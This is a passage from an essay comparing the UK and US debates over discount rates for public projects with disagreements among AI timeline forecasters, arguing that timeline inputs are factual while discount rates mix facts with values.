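| Adjustment for rare disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Rate before project risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The higher n and the lower growth rate almost cancel out. Nearly all of the reduction in the formula's result comes from the allowance for disasters, the kind of consideration Weitzman had emphasised. Freeman and Groom also compared the result with yields on inflation-protected government bonds, which were close to 2%. The ethical and market approaches now give nearly the same risk-free rate in Britain, so the choice between them matters less than it did in 2006.

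The government announced the cut to 3% in September. According to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), the government wanted to give more weight to benefits that take years to arrive. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers fully accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations and partly accepted another five. HM Treasury added its new approach to discounting to *The Green Book* (2013), its online guide to judging public projects, on 28 October.

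The review also proposed lower rates for later years. Under its schedule, £1 of ordinary benefits in a hundred years is worth about 8 pence today. If the £1 comes from a project that pays off most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations, it is worth 34 pence, more than at Stern's rate.

The United States has changed its discount rates more abruptly. Freeman and Groom report that official guidance from 2003 called for agencies to use both 3% and 7%. New guidance replaced these with 2% in 2023, and President Trump restored the old rates by executive order in 2025. The restored 3% rate is based on bond returns from the thirty years before 2003. A dollar of benefits in a hundred years is worth 14 cents today at 2%, 5 cents at 3% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%.

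### How AI timelines differ

Discount rates combine facts with values. By 2106 economists will know how fast consumption grew, but no observation will settle how much people in 2006 should have cared about people in 2106, so someone who rejects Stern's ethics need not be mistaken. AI timelines are predictions, so their inputs are factual even when nobody can measure them yet. If developers build an Automated Coder, they will learn roughly how much effective compute it took, and a forecaster who still disputes the figure will be mistaken.

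GATE, which Epoch AI also calls an integrated assessment model, comes closest to an exception, because its planner weighs consumption now against consumption later, as DICE does. A more patient planner would invest more in chips and research, so the planner's patience affects when AI automates the economy. But this preference is meant to describe how investors behave, so it is a factual matter too. Values become important when people decide what to do about a forecast. Two people who both expect an Automated Coder in 2028 could still disagree about whether to slow its development.

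The climate dispute was also easier to trace. Stern and Nordhaus could each write their discount rate as three numbers, and one pair of runs reproduced most of the gap in carbon prices. The AI Futures Model has many more inputs, and some of Kokotajlo's disagreement with Lifland is about intuitions that no input represents.

In both fields, a prominent dispute over one input has drawn attention away from other parts of the model. Britain's official formula used a growth figure of 2%, an average for 1949 to 1999, until 2026, although anyone could have updated it. Cotra's readers likewise argued about horizon lengths and brain comparisons while her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Doubtful equations are harder to notice than outdated numbers, because changing an input doesn't change the equations. Arguing about the discount rate could not show economists whether six degrees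 of warming would cost 8% of output or half of it. Similarly, comparing forecasters' compute requirements doesn't test whether effective compute determines what AI can do.
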